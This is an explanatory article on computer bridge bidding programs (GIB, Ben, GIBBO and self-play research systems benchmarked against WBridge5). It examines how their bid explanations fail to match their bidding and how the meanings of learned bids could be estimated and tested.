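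This argument works only if the partner relies on the description. According to Dali, when GIB simulates the hidden hands, it checks only whether each hand is possible given the auction. If that test matches the published description, a GIB partner will expect the 8-point invitation no more than the opponents do, which is roughly what Law 40 requires of a departure. But a human who plays with GIB every day has learned to expect the 8.

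These threads don't show how often GIB's descriptions fail, because players post the surprising hands and not the ordinary ones. The cap on deviations might also have made GIB play worse. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* reports that advanced GIB averaged 61.57 percent and basic GIB 57.69 percent in one BBO tournament with 17,549 players. Those scores depend on card play as well as bidding, so they don't show how much the deviations contributed.

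### Ben's borrowed explanations

BBO launched its own version of Ben in January 2024. This version bids using neural networks that Dali trained to imitate GIB, and Dali wrote in *Ben on BBO* that it had no explicit concept of a system or a convention. For instance, nobody had programmed it to open one notrump with 15 to 17 points. It did so reliably because GIB did, but Dali had also seen it open one notrump on some hands with 14.

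Ben therefore had no rules to produce descriptions from. BBO's release notes (2024) list bidding explanations "borrowed" from GIB. A player who clicks on Ben's bid sees the meaning it would have had if GIB had made it. The description is accurate where Ben imitated GIB well, and may be wrong elsewhere, most often in long or unusual auctions that were rare in the training data.

Many of the reported failures involve Blackwood, a convention in which a player bids four notrump to ask how many "key cards" their partner holds, meaning the four aces and the king of trumps. In one common version, a reply of five clubs shows zero or three. Within days of the launch, a player found that Ben had given the reply for zero or three when it had two. The player suggested that programmers write these replies by hand, and Dali agreed. In March 2024, BBO added some bidding rules to make Ben follow conventions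 such as Blackwood more closely.

The problem was still occurring in October 2025, when puluke (2025) reported an example in *GIB Bid description doesn’t match GIB behavior*. They had bid four notrump, which the website described as a "quantitative" invitation to six notrump, meaning a bid that asks about general strength, not aces. The robot replied five clubs, with the description "zero or three key cards". That description contradicts the first because it treats four notrump as a question about key cards.

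Although puluke had blamed GIB, the robot was Ben. A BBO administrator replied that Ben's explanations didn't always match its decisions and that the company was working on the problem. The administrator advised players to take the explanations "with a grain of salt" in the meantime.

A borrowed explanation can also damage the bidding. In July 2025, a player wrote in *Ben on BBO* that their robot partner, Ben, had bid three hearts, which the website explained as showing at least six clubs and five hearts. Ben had six hearts and one club. It then used Blackwood, apparently with clubs as trumps, and passed the player's reply of five clubs. The contract failed by one trick, although the player thought six hearts, six spades and six notrump all had a chance.

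Another user, smerriman, offered a likely explanation. BBO had made Ben take its Blackwood continuations from GIB's database because Ben had learned the convention poorly. The copy of GIB that supplied them seemed to have a faulty entry for three hearts. Ben had probably meant to ask about key cards for hearts, but the next step relied on a description that listed clubs instead. Dali asked for the hand in order to investigate.

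Ben has information that someone could use to build a better explanation. Dali wrote that when Ben simulates an auction, it estimates how likely each possible hand is. These likelihoods amount to an estimate of what the bid means to Ben. The website shows players GIB's text instead, so an opponent who clicks on a bid gets less information about Ben's method than Ben's partner uses.

### GIBBO, a new engine with the old descriptions

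BBO replaced GIB with an upgraded version, GIBBO, on December 16, 2025 (BBO, 2025). GIBBO uses the same bidding rules and conventions, but a neural network now estimates how many tricks a contract will make. This is fast enough that even the basic robot can run simulations during the auction. In a test over 4,000 deals, basic GIBBO beat basic GIB by 0.9 IMPs a deal. The upgrade also improved card play, so better bidding accounts for only part of this gain.

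Basic GIB used to pass whenever no rule covered its hand. In an interview with BBO (2026), Dali said that GIBBO tries to find a reasonable bid instead. That bid may be sensible even if the database has no good description for it. Asked to imagine GIBBO as a human player, Dali described someone strong but stubborn, who would occasionally do something unexpected and "give an explanation that nobody else can relate to". GIBBO also takes other players' bids literally, which makes it easier to fool than a person. Two readers commented that they still saw replies to four notrump that didn't match GIBBO's description.

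pescetom (2026), in *Dubious calls and worse explanations*, reported another case in January. After an opponent's weak opening, pescetom's robot partner doubled, with a description that promised at least four hearts, and pescetom bid three hearts on a weak hand. The robot raised to four hearts, supposedly showing 15 high-card points. It turned out to have three hearts and too few points.

Several players replied that pescetom had misled the robot first. In the robot's system, three hearts promised at least 9 points, and a weaker hand should have started with two notrump, a convention called Lebensohl. But pescetom, who is Italian, remembered the description of two notrump as giving the convention's name but not its range, 0 to 8 points. Italian players tend to use a different method in that position, and pescetom thought they would have understood the range easily. The championship's list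 of permitted statements doesn't include convention names, so a developer describing the same bid there would have had to write "up to 8 total points".

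## What do programs that teach themselves to bid learn?

Ben learned to bid by imitating GIB, and people wrote GIB's rules, so both programs use a system that somebody has put into words. Since 2016, researchers have also trained networks by self-play, without giving them any system. Several of these networks have outbid WBridge5, the 2005 computer champion. But nobody told WBridge5 what its opponents' bids meant, so the size of these victories is hard to interpret.

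### WBridge5 as the yardstick

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) reports that WBridge5 won the World Computer-Bridge Championship six times and came second seven times, and that researchers use it as the standard opponent because it is free, although its source code is closed. Its hand-written bidding follows human conventions. In a public dataset of one million deals it played against itself, it uses Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system that the American Contract Bridge League devised in the 1980s.

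The research matches leave out the card play. When the auction ends, software calculates the double-dummy result, which is the number of tricks each side would take if all four hands were visible and everyone played perfectly. This is much faster than playing out the cards, and it removes differences in card-playing skill. Otherwise, the format is a team match between copies of the learned program and copies of WBridge5.

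Averaging this over many deals gives a margin in IMPs per deal. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, describe 0.1 IMPs per deal as a significant difference in computer bridge, even though a single deal can be worth 24 IMPs. They put the gap between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal.

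Each margin should come with a standard error, which shows how far the luck of the deal might have moved it. As a rule of thumb, the true margin is within two standard errors of the measured one about 95 percent of the time.

### Learning against silent opponents

In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) began with an easier problem, in which the opponents always pass. Human pairs practice bidding this way too. Yeh and Lin generated 140,000 random pairs of North-South hands, using 100,000 for training and 20,000 for the final test. For each pair, they dealt the remaining cards to the opponents in five ways and averaged each possible contract's double-dummy score over the five deals. They then rated each contract by how many IMPs it fell short of the best one available.

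The program received the player's 13 cards and the bids so far, but no high-card points or other human measures of a hand. It estimated the loss from each possible bid and chose the one with the smallest loss. An opening bid is hard to evaluate because only the final contract is scored. Yeh and Lin therefore had the program finish the auction, and judged the opening by the loss from the contract it reached. The usual method would have judged each bid by the program's own estimate for the next one, so errors would have accumulated.

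The program also had to try unfamiliar bids to learn whether they were good. In many games a program can do this by making an occasional random move, but a random bid in bridge misleads the partner, who then replies badly. When Yeh and Lin made 5 percent or more of the bids random, the results were worse than with no deliberate experiments. Favoring bids that the program had seldom tried worked better.

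The best version fell short of the ideal contract by an average of 2.70 IMPs per deal, and WBridge5 by 3.00. In a later journal version with the same title, Yeh, Hsieh and Lin admit that the comparison is "not fully fair to Wbridge5", because WBridge5's bidding system allows for opponents who bid. For example, human players open some weak hands to make bidding harder for their opponents, which achieves nothing if the opponents always pass.

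This program really developed the one-diamond opening that shows hearts, which earlier sections used as an imaginary example. It opened one diamond with at least five hearts and 10 points, and one heart with at least five spades and 12 points. Its opening bid of one notrump, which shows a balanced hand in most human systems, showed at least six diamonds. It never opened two clubs, two diamonds or two spades.

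### Learning when both sides bid

Two groups worked on the full auction in 2019. Jiang Rong, Tao Qin and Bo An used two networks, one to estimate the partner's cards and another that used this estimate to choose a call. They trained the networks first on human experts' auctions and then through self-play. Their system beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs per deal, but Tian and colleagues could not fully reproduce the system.

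Gong, Jiang and Tian, who also wrote the 2020 paper, used no human auctions and instead relied on actor-critic, a method in which a network learns both to choose calls and to predict the score. A call becomes more likely if it leads to a better score than predicted. Their program beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal in a test of only 64 deals.

Lockhart and colleagues report a standard error of 0.27 for this result, which seems too small. In the larger tests described below, the reported errors imply that results on single deals have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 IMPs. Over 64 deals, that would give a standard error of 0.6 to 0.9, so the program's lead could easily have been luck. When Tian and colleagues trained a network in a similar way and tested it on 1,000 deals, it won by 0.29 with a standard error of 0.22, which is also compatible with no real advantage.

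### How self-play settles on a code

Tian and colleagues thought self-play was getting stuck in mediocre bidding systems, and they used a small communication game to show how. A sender receives a secret number and sends a fixed number of signals, each 0 or 1. A guesser sees the signals and names a number. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

With three signals there are eight possible messages for eight possible numbers, so a code can give each number its own message. There are 40,320 such codes, all equally good, but the players need to use the same one to get a perfect score. If the sender and guesser each picked one of these codes at random, they would be right only one time in eight on average, no better than guessing without any signals.

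Players can also get stuck with a code that is less than perfect. Suppose there are two signals and four numbers, and the players have settled on this code:

| Secret number | Message sent | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |

The sender never uses the message 11, and the guesser would answer 0 if it arrived. The players are right three times out of four and fail when the number is 3. Using 11 to mean 3 would raise their score, but only if both players change together. If only the sender changes, the guesser answers 0 when 11 arrives and is still wrong. A change by the guesser alone has no effect because the sender never sends 11. Ordinary self-play evaluates one player's change while treating the other players as fixed, so neither change is rewarded.

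The problem worsened as the messages grew longer. An actor-critic program averaged 0.60 with three signals, 0.57 with five and only 0.02 with seven. To fix this, Tian and colleagues proposed joint policy search, which tests changes to both players' policies at once. When they applied it to solutions that another algorithm had found, it achieved a perfect score at every length they tried.

Bridge partners have less freedom than these players, because bids must go up and any bid may become the contract. A pair could hardly use seven notrump to show a weak hand, for example. But partners can still give the bids many different meanings. Yeh and colleagues retrained their program with hints from each of three human systems, taking the opening bid from that system in a tenth of the training auctions. A two-club opening, which the original program never used, came to show long hearts and long spades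 after hints from Standard American. It showed at least six clubs and 10 to 15 points after hints from a Chinese version of Precision, a system built around a strong one-club opening. It showed long hearts and at least 16 points after hints from the third system.

With up to four bids allowed, the programs' average losses ranged only from 2.70 to 2.75 IMPs, but a partner using one of their bidding systems would badly misread an opener using another. A good score is therefore little guide to what a program's bids mean. For the same reason, developers who retrain a network from scratch can't assume that its old convention card still applies.

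### An aggressive system

To apply joint policy search to bridge, Tian and colleagues started with a network that had learned by ordinary self-play on 2.5 million random deals. In a small share of later training games, the software stopped the auction and tried different combinations of a player's call and the partner's next call. It assumed the opponents would keep bidding as before, and completed the auction 25 times for each combination. The network then trained on the best combinations.

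After 14 days of training, the program beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. This was the largest margin among three versions. The other two, after two days of training, won by 0.44 and 0.38, but the errors are too large to tell which version was best.

The margin of 0.63 is nearly three standard errors above zero, which gives 99.8 percent confidence that the program is better than WBridge5 on average. Tian and colleagues describe this figure as the chance of winning a standard match, but that chance is lower because luck matters much more in a short match. If the true margin is 0.63, the same figures imply that the program would win a 64-deal match only about three times in four.

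To see what system the program had learned, Tian and colleagues examined the hands on which one of their best models made each opening bid. They compared them with Standard American Yellow Card:

| Opening bid | Learned system | Standard American Yellow Card |
|---|---|---|
| One club | 10+ points | 12+ points, 3+ clubs |
| One diamond | 8–18 points, at most 3 hearts and 3 spades | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds |
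| One heart | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts | 12+ points, 5+ hearts |
| One spade | 4–16 points, 4–6 spades | 12+ points, 5+ spades |
| One notrump | 12–17 points, balanced | 15–17 points, balanced |
| Two clubs | 6–13 points, 5+ clubs | 22+ points |
| Two diamonds | 6–13 points, 5+ diamonds | 5–11 points, 6+ diamonds |
| Two hearts | 8–15 points, 5+ hearts | 5–11 points, 6+ hearts |
| Two spades | 8–15 points, 5+ spades | 5–11 points, 6+ spades |

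Tian and colleagues call the system "semi-natural" because many of the bids show the suit they name. A human player would be most surprised by the hand strength the bids show. An average hand has 10 points, but the program may open one heart with 4. In Standard American, opening two hearts also shows a weaker hand than opening one heart, but the program requires more points for two hearts than for one.

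Opening with weak hands takes away bidding space that the opponents need. Double-dummy scoring may also have encouraged the habit. In a real game, opponents can use what a bid tells them when they play their cards. Double-dummy analysis assumes that they can already see all the cards, so the program lost nothing in the card play by describing its hand.

The final contracts were much more conventional. The most common were two hearts, two spades and one notrump, and the auctions typically lasted six to 15 calls.

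The table would make a poor convention card. A hand with 10 points and five hearts fits the descriptions of one club, one heart and two hearts, so an opponent couldn't tell which bid the program would choose. The ranges also don't show whether the program opens one heart with 4 points regularly or only once in a thousand deals.

### Starting from WBridge5's own bidding

The largest margins have come from programs that began by copying WBridge5. Lockhart and colleagues trained a network to imitate WBridge5, then improved it through search and self-play. The program that played best with a copy of itself as partner won by 0.85 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.05.

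Kita and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, combined existing methods in a similar way and released their code and models. Their program won by 1.24 IMPs per deal. They also tried and failed to repeat the 2019 victory of Gong, Jiang and Tian without any initial training on existing auctions. The evidence that a program can learn good competitive bidding from scratch therefore rests mainly on one group's work. The failure doesn't prove the original result wrong, since small details of training can matter a great deal.

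| Program | Bidding data used at the start | Test deals | Margin over WBridge5 (IMPs per deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Lin | None | 20,000, opponents always pass | 0.31 (difference in average cost) |
| Rong, Qin and An | Human experts | – | 0.25 |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | None | 64 | 0.41 ± 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues | None | 1,000 | 0.63 ± 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | WBridge5 | 10,000 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
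| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5 | 1,000 | 1.24 ± 0.19 |

The tests differ too much for the table to serve as an exact ranking. Lockhart and colleagues, for instance, scored every deal as if neither side were vulnerable. This makes the bonuses and penalties smaller, and probably the margin too.

Newer work still uses WBridge5 as a benchmark. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* describes another program that outperforms it by combining supervised learning, self-play and search during the auction. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports on algorithms that language models helped to develop, with mixed results in bridge. In one of five runs, the bidding rule rewarded suit bids without any upper limit, so auctions climbed to contracts for all 13 tricks, which then failed. With search added, the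 program from that run comfortably beat the version without search but still lost more than 5,000 points per deal to WBridge5. A bidding program's success against a version of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an unrelated program.

### Matches against people

No program appears to have beaten top human pairs at the full game, including the auction. Kita and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none had been shown to do so consistently, and no such match seems to have taken place since. Programs have long been better at playing the cards than at bidding. Yeh and Lin mention that GIB came 12th among 35 professional players in a 1998 contest without bidding. In 2022 a French program called Nook outscored human champions, but it played only as declarer and did not bid or defend.

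By contrast, a program has beaten one of the best human players at Stratego, a board game in which two players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program that trained on 163 million games against itself, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Ataraxos had no partner and didn't have to explain anything to Niemeijer. A self-trained bridge pair would need a usable description of its system before a fair match could begin.

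The lack of a victory in bridge may reflect too few serious attempts as much as a lack of ability. A margin of 1.24 IMPs over WBridge5 is close to the gap between an advanced amateur team and a top professional team. But that margin measures only bidding, and WBridge5 bids for real card play rather than double-dummy results.

### Did WBridge5 misunderstand the bids?

A more serious objection to the margins is that some of the learned programs' gains may have come from confusing WBridge5, which would be illegal in the full game. Lockhart and colleagues state that they ignored bridge's disclosure requirements, as earlier researchers had done, so WBridge5 had to interpret its opponents' calls as if they came from a human bidding system.

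The light openings show how this could happen. Suppose Tian and colleagues' program opens one heart with 6 points, and the next player, a copy of WBridge5, has 15. The other two hands share 19 points, so WBridge5's partner has 9 or 10 on average. Together they are close to the 25 points normally needed for a game contract. But if WBridge5 assumes that the opener has at least 12 points, it will estimate that the other two hands share at most 13, with about 6 in its partner's hand. It may then miss a game it could have made. An opponent who knew that the bid showed 4 to 16 points would have more reason to keep looking for a game.

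Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, because WBridge5 keeps to human conventions while their program can be "creative". They leave the problem for future work.

However, the network would also have misread WBridge5's bids, because it had only ever bid against copies of itself. For example, WBridge5's opening of two clubs shows a very strong hand in Standard American, but in the network's system it shows at least five clubs and no more than 13 points. The network's opponents in training used the same system and had learned to respond to it, so its methods must have worked reasonably well against opponents that were used to them. We can't tell from either point how much of the 0.63 IMPs would remain if both sides explained their bids.

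Lockhart and colleagues partly checked whether their programs' gains came from exploiting weaknesses in WBridge5's bidding. On about 20 percent of the deals, one side never bids, whichever programs are playing. They reason that a program can't exploit those weaknesses on these deals, since the silent side would have passed anyway. Their best programs still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal when playing with a copy of themselves and 0.24 when playing with WBridge5 as a partner, so they were better than WBridge5 at finding the right contract when their opponents didn't bid.

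If the 0.37 belongs to the program that won by 0.85 overall, the uncontested deals contributed only about 0.07 of that 0.85. The rest came from the other 80 percent of deals, on which both sides might bid and the program gained almost 1 IMP per deal. The check doesn't show how much of this gain came from better judgment and how much from misunderstanding.

Other evidence suggests that misunderstanding played a small part in these programs' results. They began as imitations of WBridge5, and even after training they were better partners for it than another copy of WBridge5 was. That would be very unlikely if WBridge5 had often misread their bids.

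This reassurance doesn't extend to networks trained without human data. Tian and colleagues' program never learned WBridge5's system, and its one-heart opening alone would regularly mislead a partner who expected 12 points. Tian and colleagues also didn't publish separate results for deals on which only one side bids. Yeh and Lin's experiment comes closest to such a test, because their opponents passed on every deal and so couldn't be misled into a bad bid. It suggests that a program can invent a good code for finding its own side's best contract. But a light opening bid is most useful when the opponents also want to bid, and nobody has separated the strength of a self-taught system from the advantage of keeping it secret in those auctions.

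## How can the meaning of a learned bid be worked out and checked?

A self-taught program's policy gives the probability of each call for a given hand. To explain the program's bids, its developers have to work backwards from this to the probability of each hand given a call.

These probabilities can be very different. For example, a program might make a certain call on every hand with 20 points but on only one in ten hands with 9 points. When it makes the call, it is still more likely to have 9 points than 20, because hands with 9 points are about 14 times as common. Someone who looked only at the policy might miss this and think the call showed strength.

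Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from evidence back to its cause, allows for this:

P(hand | auction, call) ∝ P(hand | auction) × P(call | hand, auction)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the meaning of the call. On the right, P(hand | auction) is how likely the hand was before the player made the call, and P(call | hand, auction) is the policy's output. Dividing each product by the sum for all possible hands turns it into a probability.

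### A bid with eight possible hands

A toy game shows how the rule works. A hand is just a strength from 0 to 7, each equally likely, and a player can either open or pass. The program always opens with 3, 4 or 5, opens half the time with 7, and otherwise passes.

In 16 typical deals, each strength comes up twice. The program opens seven times, twice each with strengths 3, 4 and 5, and once with strength 7. Its opening therefore means a probability of 2/7 for each of strengths 3, 4 and 5, and 1/7 for strength 7.

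We can compare different ways of putting this into words by assuming that an opponent treats every strength that fits a statement as equally likely. The opponent's probabilities then differ from the true ones, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The divergence is the average, over all openings, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the strength held to the opponent's probability for it.

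| Statement | Openings that break it | Information lost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | 1.05 |
| "3 to 5" | 1 in 7 | Unlimited |
| "3 to 5, with exceptions one time in seven" | None | 0.33 |
| "3 to 7" | None | 0.37 |
| "3 to 5, or 7" | None | 0.05 |
| "3 to 5, or half the time with 7" | None | 0 |

The explanation "3 to 5" is short and usually right, but an opponent who believes it completely gives a strength of 7 zero probability. No later evidence can raise that probability, so the loss is unlimited. Micro Bridge made this kind of mistake in 2015 when it ruled out a king because it treated more than 11 points as impossible for the opener.

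"3 to 7" is never wrong, but it includes 6, which the program never opens with, and makes 7 seem as likely as 3. It loses slightly more information than "3 to 5, with exceptions one time in seven", even though the latter doesn't specify the exceptions. A short description with an accurate error rate can therefore be more useful than a range wide enough to cover everything. Under the computer championship's list of permitted statements, a developer could have used only "3 to 7".

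The last statement is exact, but exact descriptions soon become long for real hands, which have 13 cards instead of a single number. A human opponent at the table has only a few seconds to take in an answer, though another program could use a much longer description.

### Estimating a hand of 13 cards

*Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) explains why a program can't simply apply Bayes' rule to real bridge. A player who has seen only their own cards has to consider about 8 billion possible hands for their partner. The calculation is also recursive, because how likely the partner was to make a call with a given hand depends on what the partner had inferred from earlier calls. Working that out requires the same calculation from the partner's position.

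Their estimation network approximates the answer directly. It takes in a player's own cards and the auction, and outputs 52 numbers, each the probability that the partner holds a particular card. A developer could get the partner's expected high-card points by multiplying each ace's probability by 4, each king's by 3 and so on, and adding the results.

Opponents couldn't be shown this estimate, however, because it depends on the cards of the player who makes it. If the estimate ruled out the partner holding the ace of spades, for example, the player would probably have that card. Opponents would need an estimate based only on what everyone at the table knows.

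Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, trained a network that comes closer to this. (They are a different group from Tian, Gong and Jiang, who developed joint policy search.) The network estimates which cards a player holds from the public history of the auction. It learned from self-play in which the opponents always passed. The software recorded the hand behind each series of calls and adjusted the network to assign a higher probability to the cards actually held.

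Each training example gives the network one actual hand, not the correct probabilities. But in a long record of openings from the toy game, two in seven would have a strength of 3, so the network that scored best on that record would give 3 a probability of 2/7. The same applies to real hands, although a network may learn the probabilities poorly for auctions that rarely appear in its training data. Its estimates also become outdated when the bidding changes, so Tian, Zou and colleagues alternated between training the bidding and training the estimates.

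Programs that bid well may not produce such an estimate. In their work on joint policy search, Tian and colleagues trained their bidding network to predict hidden cards as an additional task. As they gave the task more weight, the network's average result fell from 2.99 to 2.53 IMPs per deal. Lockhart and colleagues also found that predicting the partner's hand didn't improve their network. Developers who care only about results have little reason to include an estimate, so whoever has to explain the bids will often need to train a predictor afterward.

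Sztyber-Betley, Kołodziej and colleagues (2023), in *BridgeHand2Vec Bridge Hand Representation*, object to using 52 separate probabilities, one for each card. After a long auction, an expert can often estimate a partner's strength and shape, and perhaps the chance that the partner has a certain ace. Nobody can accurately estimate whether the partner has the two of clubs, and it seldom matters. Training that treats every card alike is therefore partly directed at details that no opponent would ask about.

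### Dealing hands that fit the auction

Sampling does not require an estimation network. In the toy game, a developer could pick strengths at random, discard 0, 1, 2 and 6, and toss a coin to decide whether to keep each 7. The remaining strengths would follow the correct distribution.

Lockhart and colleagues did this with full deals during their program's search. The program dealt the unseen cards at random and went through the auction one call at a time. If the network would have made a call 30 percent of the time with the dealt hand, the program had a 30 percent chance of keeping the deal at that step. It then used the deals it kept to simulate how the auction might continue.

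Most deals are ruled out over a long auction. The program tried at most 100,000 deals before each decision. In the final matches, if the remaining deals yielded fewer than 100 simulated continuations, it ignored the search and relied on the network alone.

A program can also keep every deal and give it a weight. Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games*, did this for Skat, a German card game in which one player opposes two others. They weighted each sampled deal by multiplying together the probabilities of all the other players' actions, given the cards in that deal. A deal received a very low weight if several of an opponent's choices would have been unlikely with those cards.

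The test was how much more likely the method was than a random guess to pick the true deal. It did better than two older methods in every type of Skat game tested, for both sides. One of the older methods used a network's separate probabilities for each card. It was much faster and considered 500,000 card arrangements, compared with as few as 20,000 for the new method, but still produced worse estimates.

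This measure is useful for comparing search methods, but it would be a poor test of disclosure because it can reward overconfidence. In the toy game, a guess based on the exact meaning of the opening is right 2.12 times as often as a random guess, on average. The false statement "3 to 5" scores higher, at 2.29, because it gains a little whenever the strength is 3, 4 or 5, and the lowest it can score when the strength is 7 is zero. The divergence in bits doesn't have this flaw, since its penalty for ruling out something true is unlimited.

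Sampling is already practical for bridge. The open-source version of Ben comes with a tutorial on dealing hands consistent with a given auction. Someone still has to summarize the sampled hands to turn them into an explanation.

### Why real bids are harder to describe

The toy game has one bid to explain, whereas bridge has about 10^47 legal auctions, and a call can mean something different in each. Human partners rely on general principles, such as "a new suit at the two level shows at least 10 points", and a list of exceptions. Self-play does not require a network's bids to follow principles that people would find simple.

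The calls a player didn't make matter most when the player passes, because the meaning of a pass depends almost entirely on which hands the player would have bid with. Passes made up 57 percent of all calls by Tian and colleagues' program.

Even human bids can be complicated to describe exactly. Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge*, asked experts to define an opening bid of four spades. Roughly, the bid shows at least seven spades and no more than 10 high-card points. The experts' full definition had 17 rules, which varied with vulnerability and with details such as how many of the top four spades the player held.

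Describing a double of that bid also took three rules. The player could have at least 13 points with no more than one spade, at least 16 with exactly two spades and three or more cards in every other suit, or at least 20. All three rules also limited the length of the other suits. "At least 13 points" is true of all these hands, but it leaves out that a player with two spades needs more.

Separate probabilities for each card can't capture an "either/or" relationship between cards. Rebstock and colleagues give the example of a player who probably has the jack of clubs or the jack of spades, but not both. If the two jacks are equally likely, each has a probability of 50 percent. Treating them as independent would mean that the player has both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half of the probability would go to hands the player is unlikely to have.

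Averages can be just as misleading. The two-diamond opening from the section on computer championships showed either a weak hand with 5 to 10 points or a strong one with 20 to 22. The average across these hands is about 11 points, which neither type can have.

A program may also use randomness differently in training and in matches. Tian and colleagues' network chose calls at random according to its probabilities in training, but always made the most likely call in tests. If a network in the toy game did the same and opened with 7 only 40 percent of the time in training, it would never open with 7 in a match. "3 to 5" would then be exactly right for its matches but wrong for its training games.

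#### When the program searches before it bids

Search during play can also make a program bid differently from the network that its developers describe. Lockhart and colleagues' best program won by 0.85 IMPs per deal with search and by 0.57 without it. In the program's simulated auctions, the players followed the network alone, because running a search within each search would have taken too much computation.

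Rebstock and colleagues faced a similar problem in Skat. They had access to the strongest program's policy, but it was too slow to run on thousands of sampled deals because it searched and drew its own inferences about the cards. They instead used networks trained on human games, which were reasonable for estimating the cards of a varied group of players but wouldn't accurately describe that particular program.

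The developers of a program that uses search could switch off the search and accept weaker bidding, or describe the network's bidding and warn opponents that the program sometimes departs from it. The warning would be more useful if it said how far the program could depart. Lockhart and colleagues' search considered at most four calls, and only those to which the network gave a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. A description of a call that included every hand on which the search could consider it would cover anything the search might choose, but it would probably be very broad.

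Developers could also describe the network and then test the description on the complete program. This is feasible because testing a description takes far fewer decisions than estimating the meaning. If the program opens one spade on one hand in 20, collecting 300 of these openings takes about 6,000 searches.

### Testing a statement by counting violations

Before a match, developers can check a statement by collecting random hands on which the program makes the call and counting those that violate the statement. A director could use the same method during a dispute.

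If a program never violates the statement in 300 independent hands, its true violation rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A program that violated the statement 1 percent of the time would get through 300 hands without a violation only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the 300th power is about 0.05. *Missing data as data* gives the general version, known as the rule of three: if something doesn't happen in *n* samples, a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*.

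Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of cases doesn't prove the drug never causes the side effect, and that the rule can be applied to subgroups. In bridge, if only 30 of the 300 hands were vulnerable, the limit for vulnerable hands would be about 10 percent, not 1 percent. A program that opened much weaker hands when not vulnerable could need a separate test for each vulnerability condition.

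The developer must test the statement on new hands, because a range such as "6 to 17 points" can't fail on the sample it came from. If the developer tests many statements, some bad ones will also pass by chance. If 200 statements each had a true violation rate of 1 percent, about ten would show no violations in a test of 300 hands.

The developer should also check whether a statement is too vague by dealing hands that fit it and measuring how often the program makes the call. Counting violations doesn't detect vagueness, because no hand can have more than 37 points and "0 to 37 points" would therefore pass for any call. In the toy game, the program opens on 70 percent of the hands that fit "3 to 7" and 88 percent of those that fit "3 to 5, or 7".

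A single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of error. Suppose a program makes a certain bid on 1 percent of hands. A description in which the program never makes that bid would predict its behavior correctly 99 percent of the time, but an opponent who had just seen the bid would learn nothing from the description.

#### Auctions that hardly ever happen

Random deals produce plenty of opening bids but few examples of any particular long auction. Ventos and colleagues generated 70 million deals to find ones on which West would open four spades and North would double, according to the experts' rules. They found 10,007, or about one in 7,000. At that rate, a developer would need to generate about 2.1 million deals to collect 300 examples.

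That is still manageable, because Tian and colleagues' software could evaluate 50,000 deals in under a minute on one graphics processor, so 2.1 million would take about 40 minutes. But finding 300 examples of an auction that happens once in 100 million deals would require 30 billion deals and more than a year on the same processor. Weighting the sampled deals can reduce the work, but if a few of them carry most of the weight, 300 deals are equivalent to fewer than 300 independent samples.

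A test might therefore miss the auctions where an explanation is most likely to be wrong. The network had few examples of them in training, and so did any estimation network trained on its games.

Some auctions may never come up in self-play, because human opponents make bids that the network's copies wouldn't make. A developer can enter such an auction by hand and see what the network bids next with various cards. But the developer has to decide which hands the human bids show, since this affects which cards are left for the program and its partner. The results of a test against one set of opponents won't necessarily apply to another.

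### Turning a program's decisions into rules

Ventos and colleagues came close to automating the whole process for a single decision. In their example, West has opened four spades, North has doubled and East has passed. South must either bid or pass, which would leave West to play four spades doubled. Experts disagree about exactly when South should bid.

The "black box" in their title was a simulation, not a neural network. For each of 1,000 South hands, it generated 1,000 deals that fitted the auction and calculated double-dummy scores for defending and for the contracts North-South might play. It then labeled the hand "pass" or "bid". Of the 961 hands left after 39 unclear cases were removed, 338 were labeled "bid".

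Two learning programs then looked for readable models that reproduced these labels. One built decision trees, in which each answer leads to another question or a decision, and the other produced lists of rules. The researchers varied the vocabulary that the models could use, such as suit lengths, points and exact hand shapes. They measured fidelity, which is how often a model agreed with the simulation on hands it hadn't been trained on:

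| Readable model | Average size | Agreement with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass | – | 65% |
| Tree with the largest vocabulary | 49 nodes | 83.7% |
| Tree with a smaller vocabulary | 22 nodes | 89.8% |
| Rules with the experts' vocabulary, quick search | 6 rules | 83.5% |
| Rules with the experts' vocabulary, thorough search | 20 rules | 88.2% |

Among the rule lists that used the experts' vocabulary, more rules meant better agreement. But the largest tree did worse than a tree half its size, because it had learned very specific conditions that helped only on its training hands.

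Bridge experts found even a tree with 15 nodes hard to read, so they rewrote one as five rules. For instance, South should bid with no spades, with at least six cards in another suit, or with at least 16 points. The other rules covered particular shapes with one or two spades. The five rules agreed with the simulation on 90.6 percent of all 961 hands. The original tree was trained on some of those hands, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

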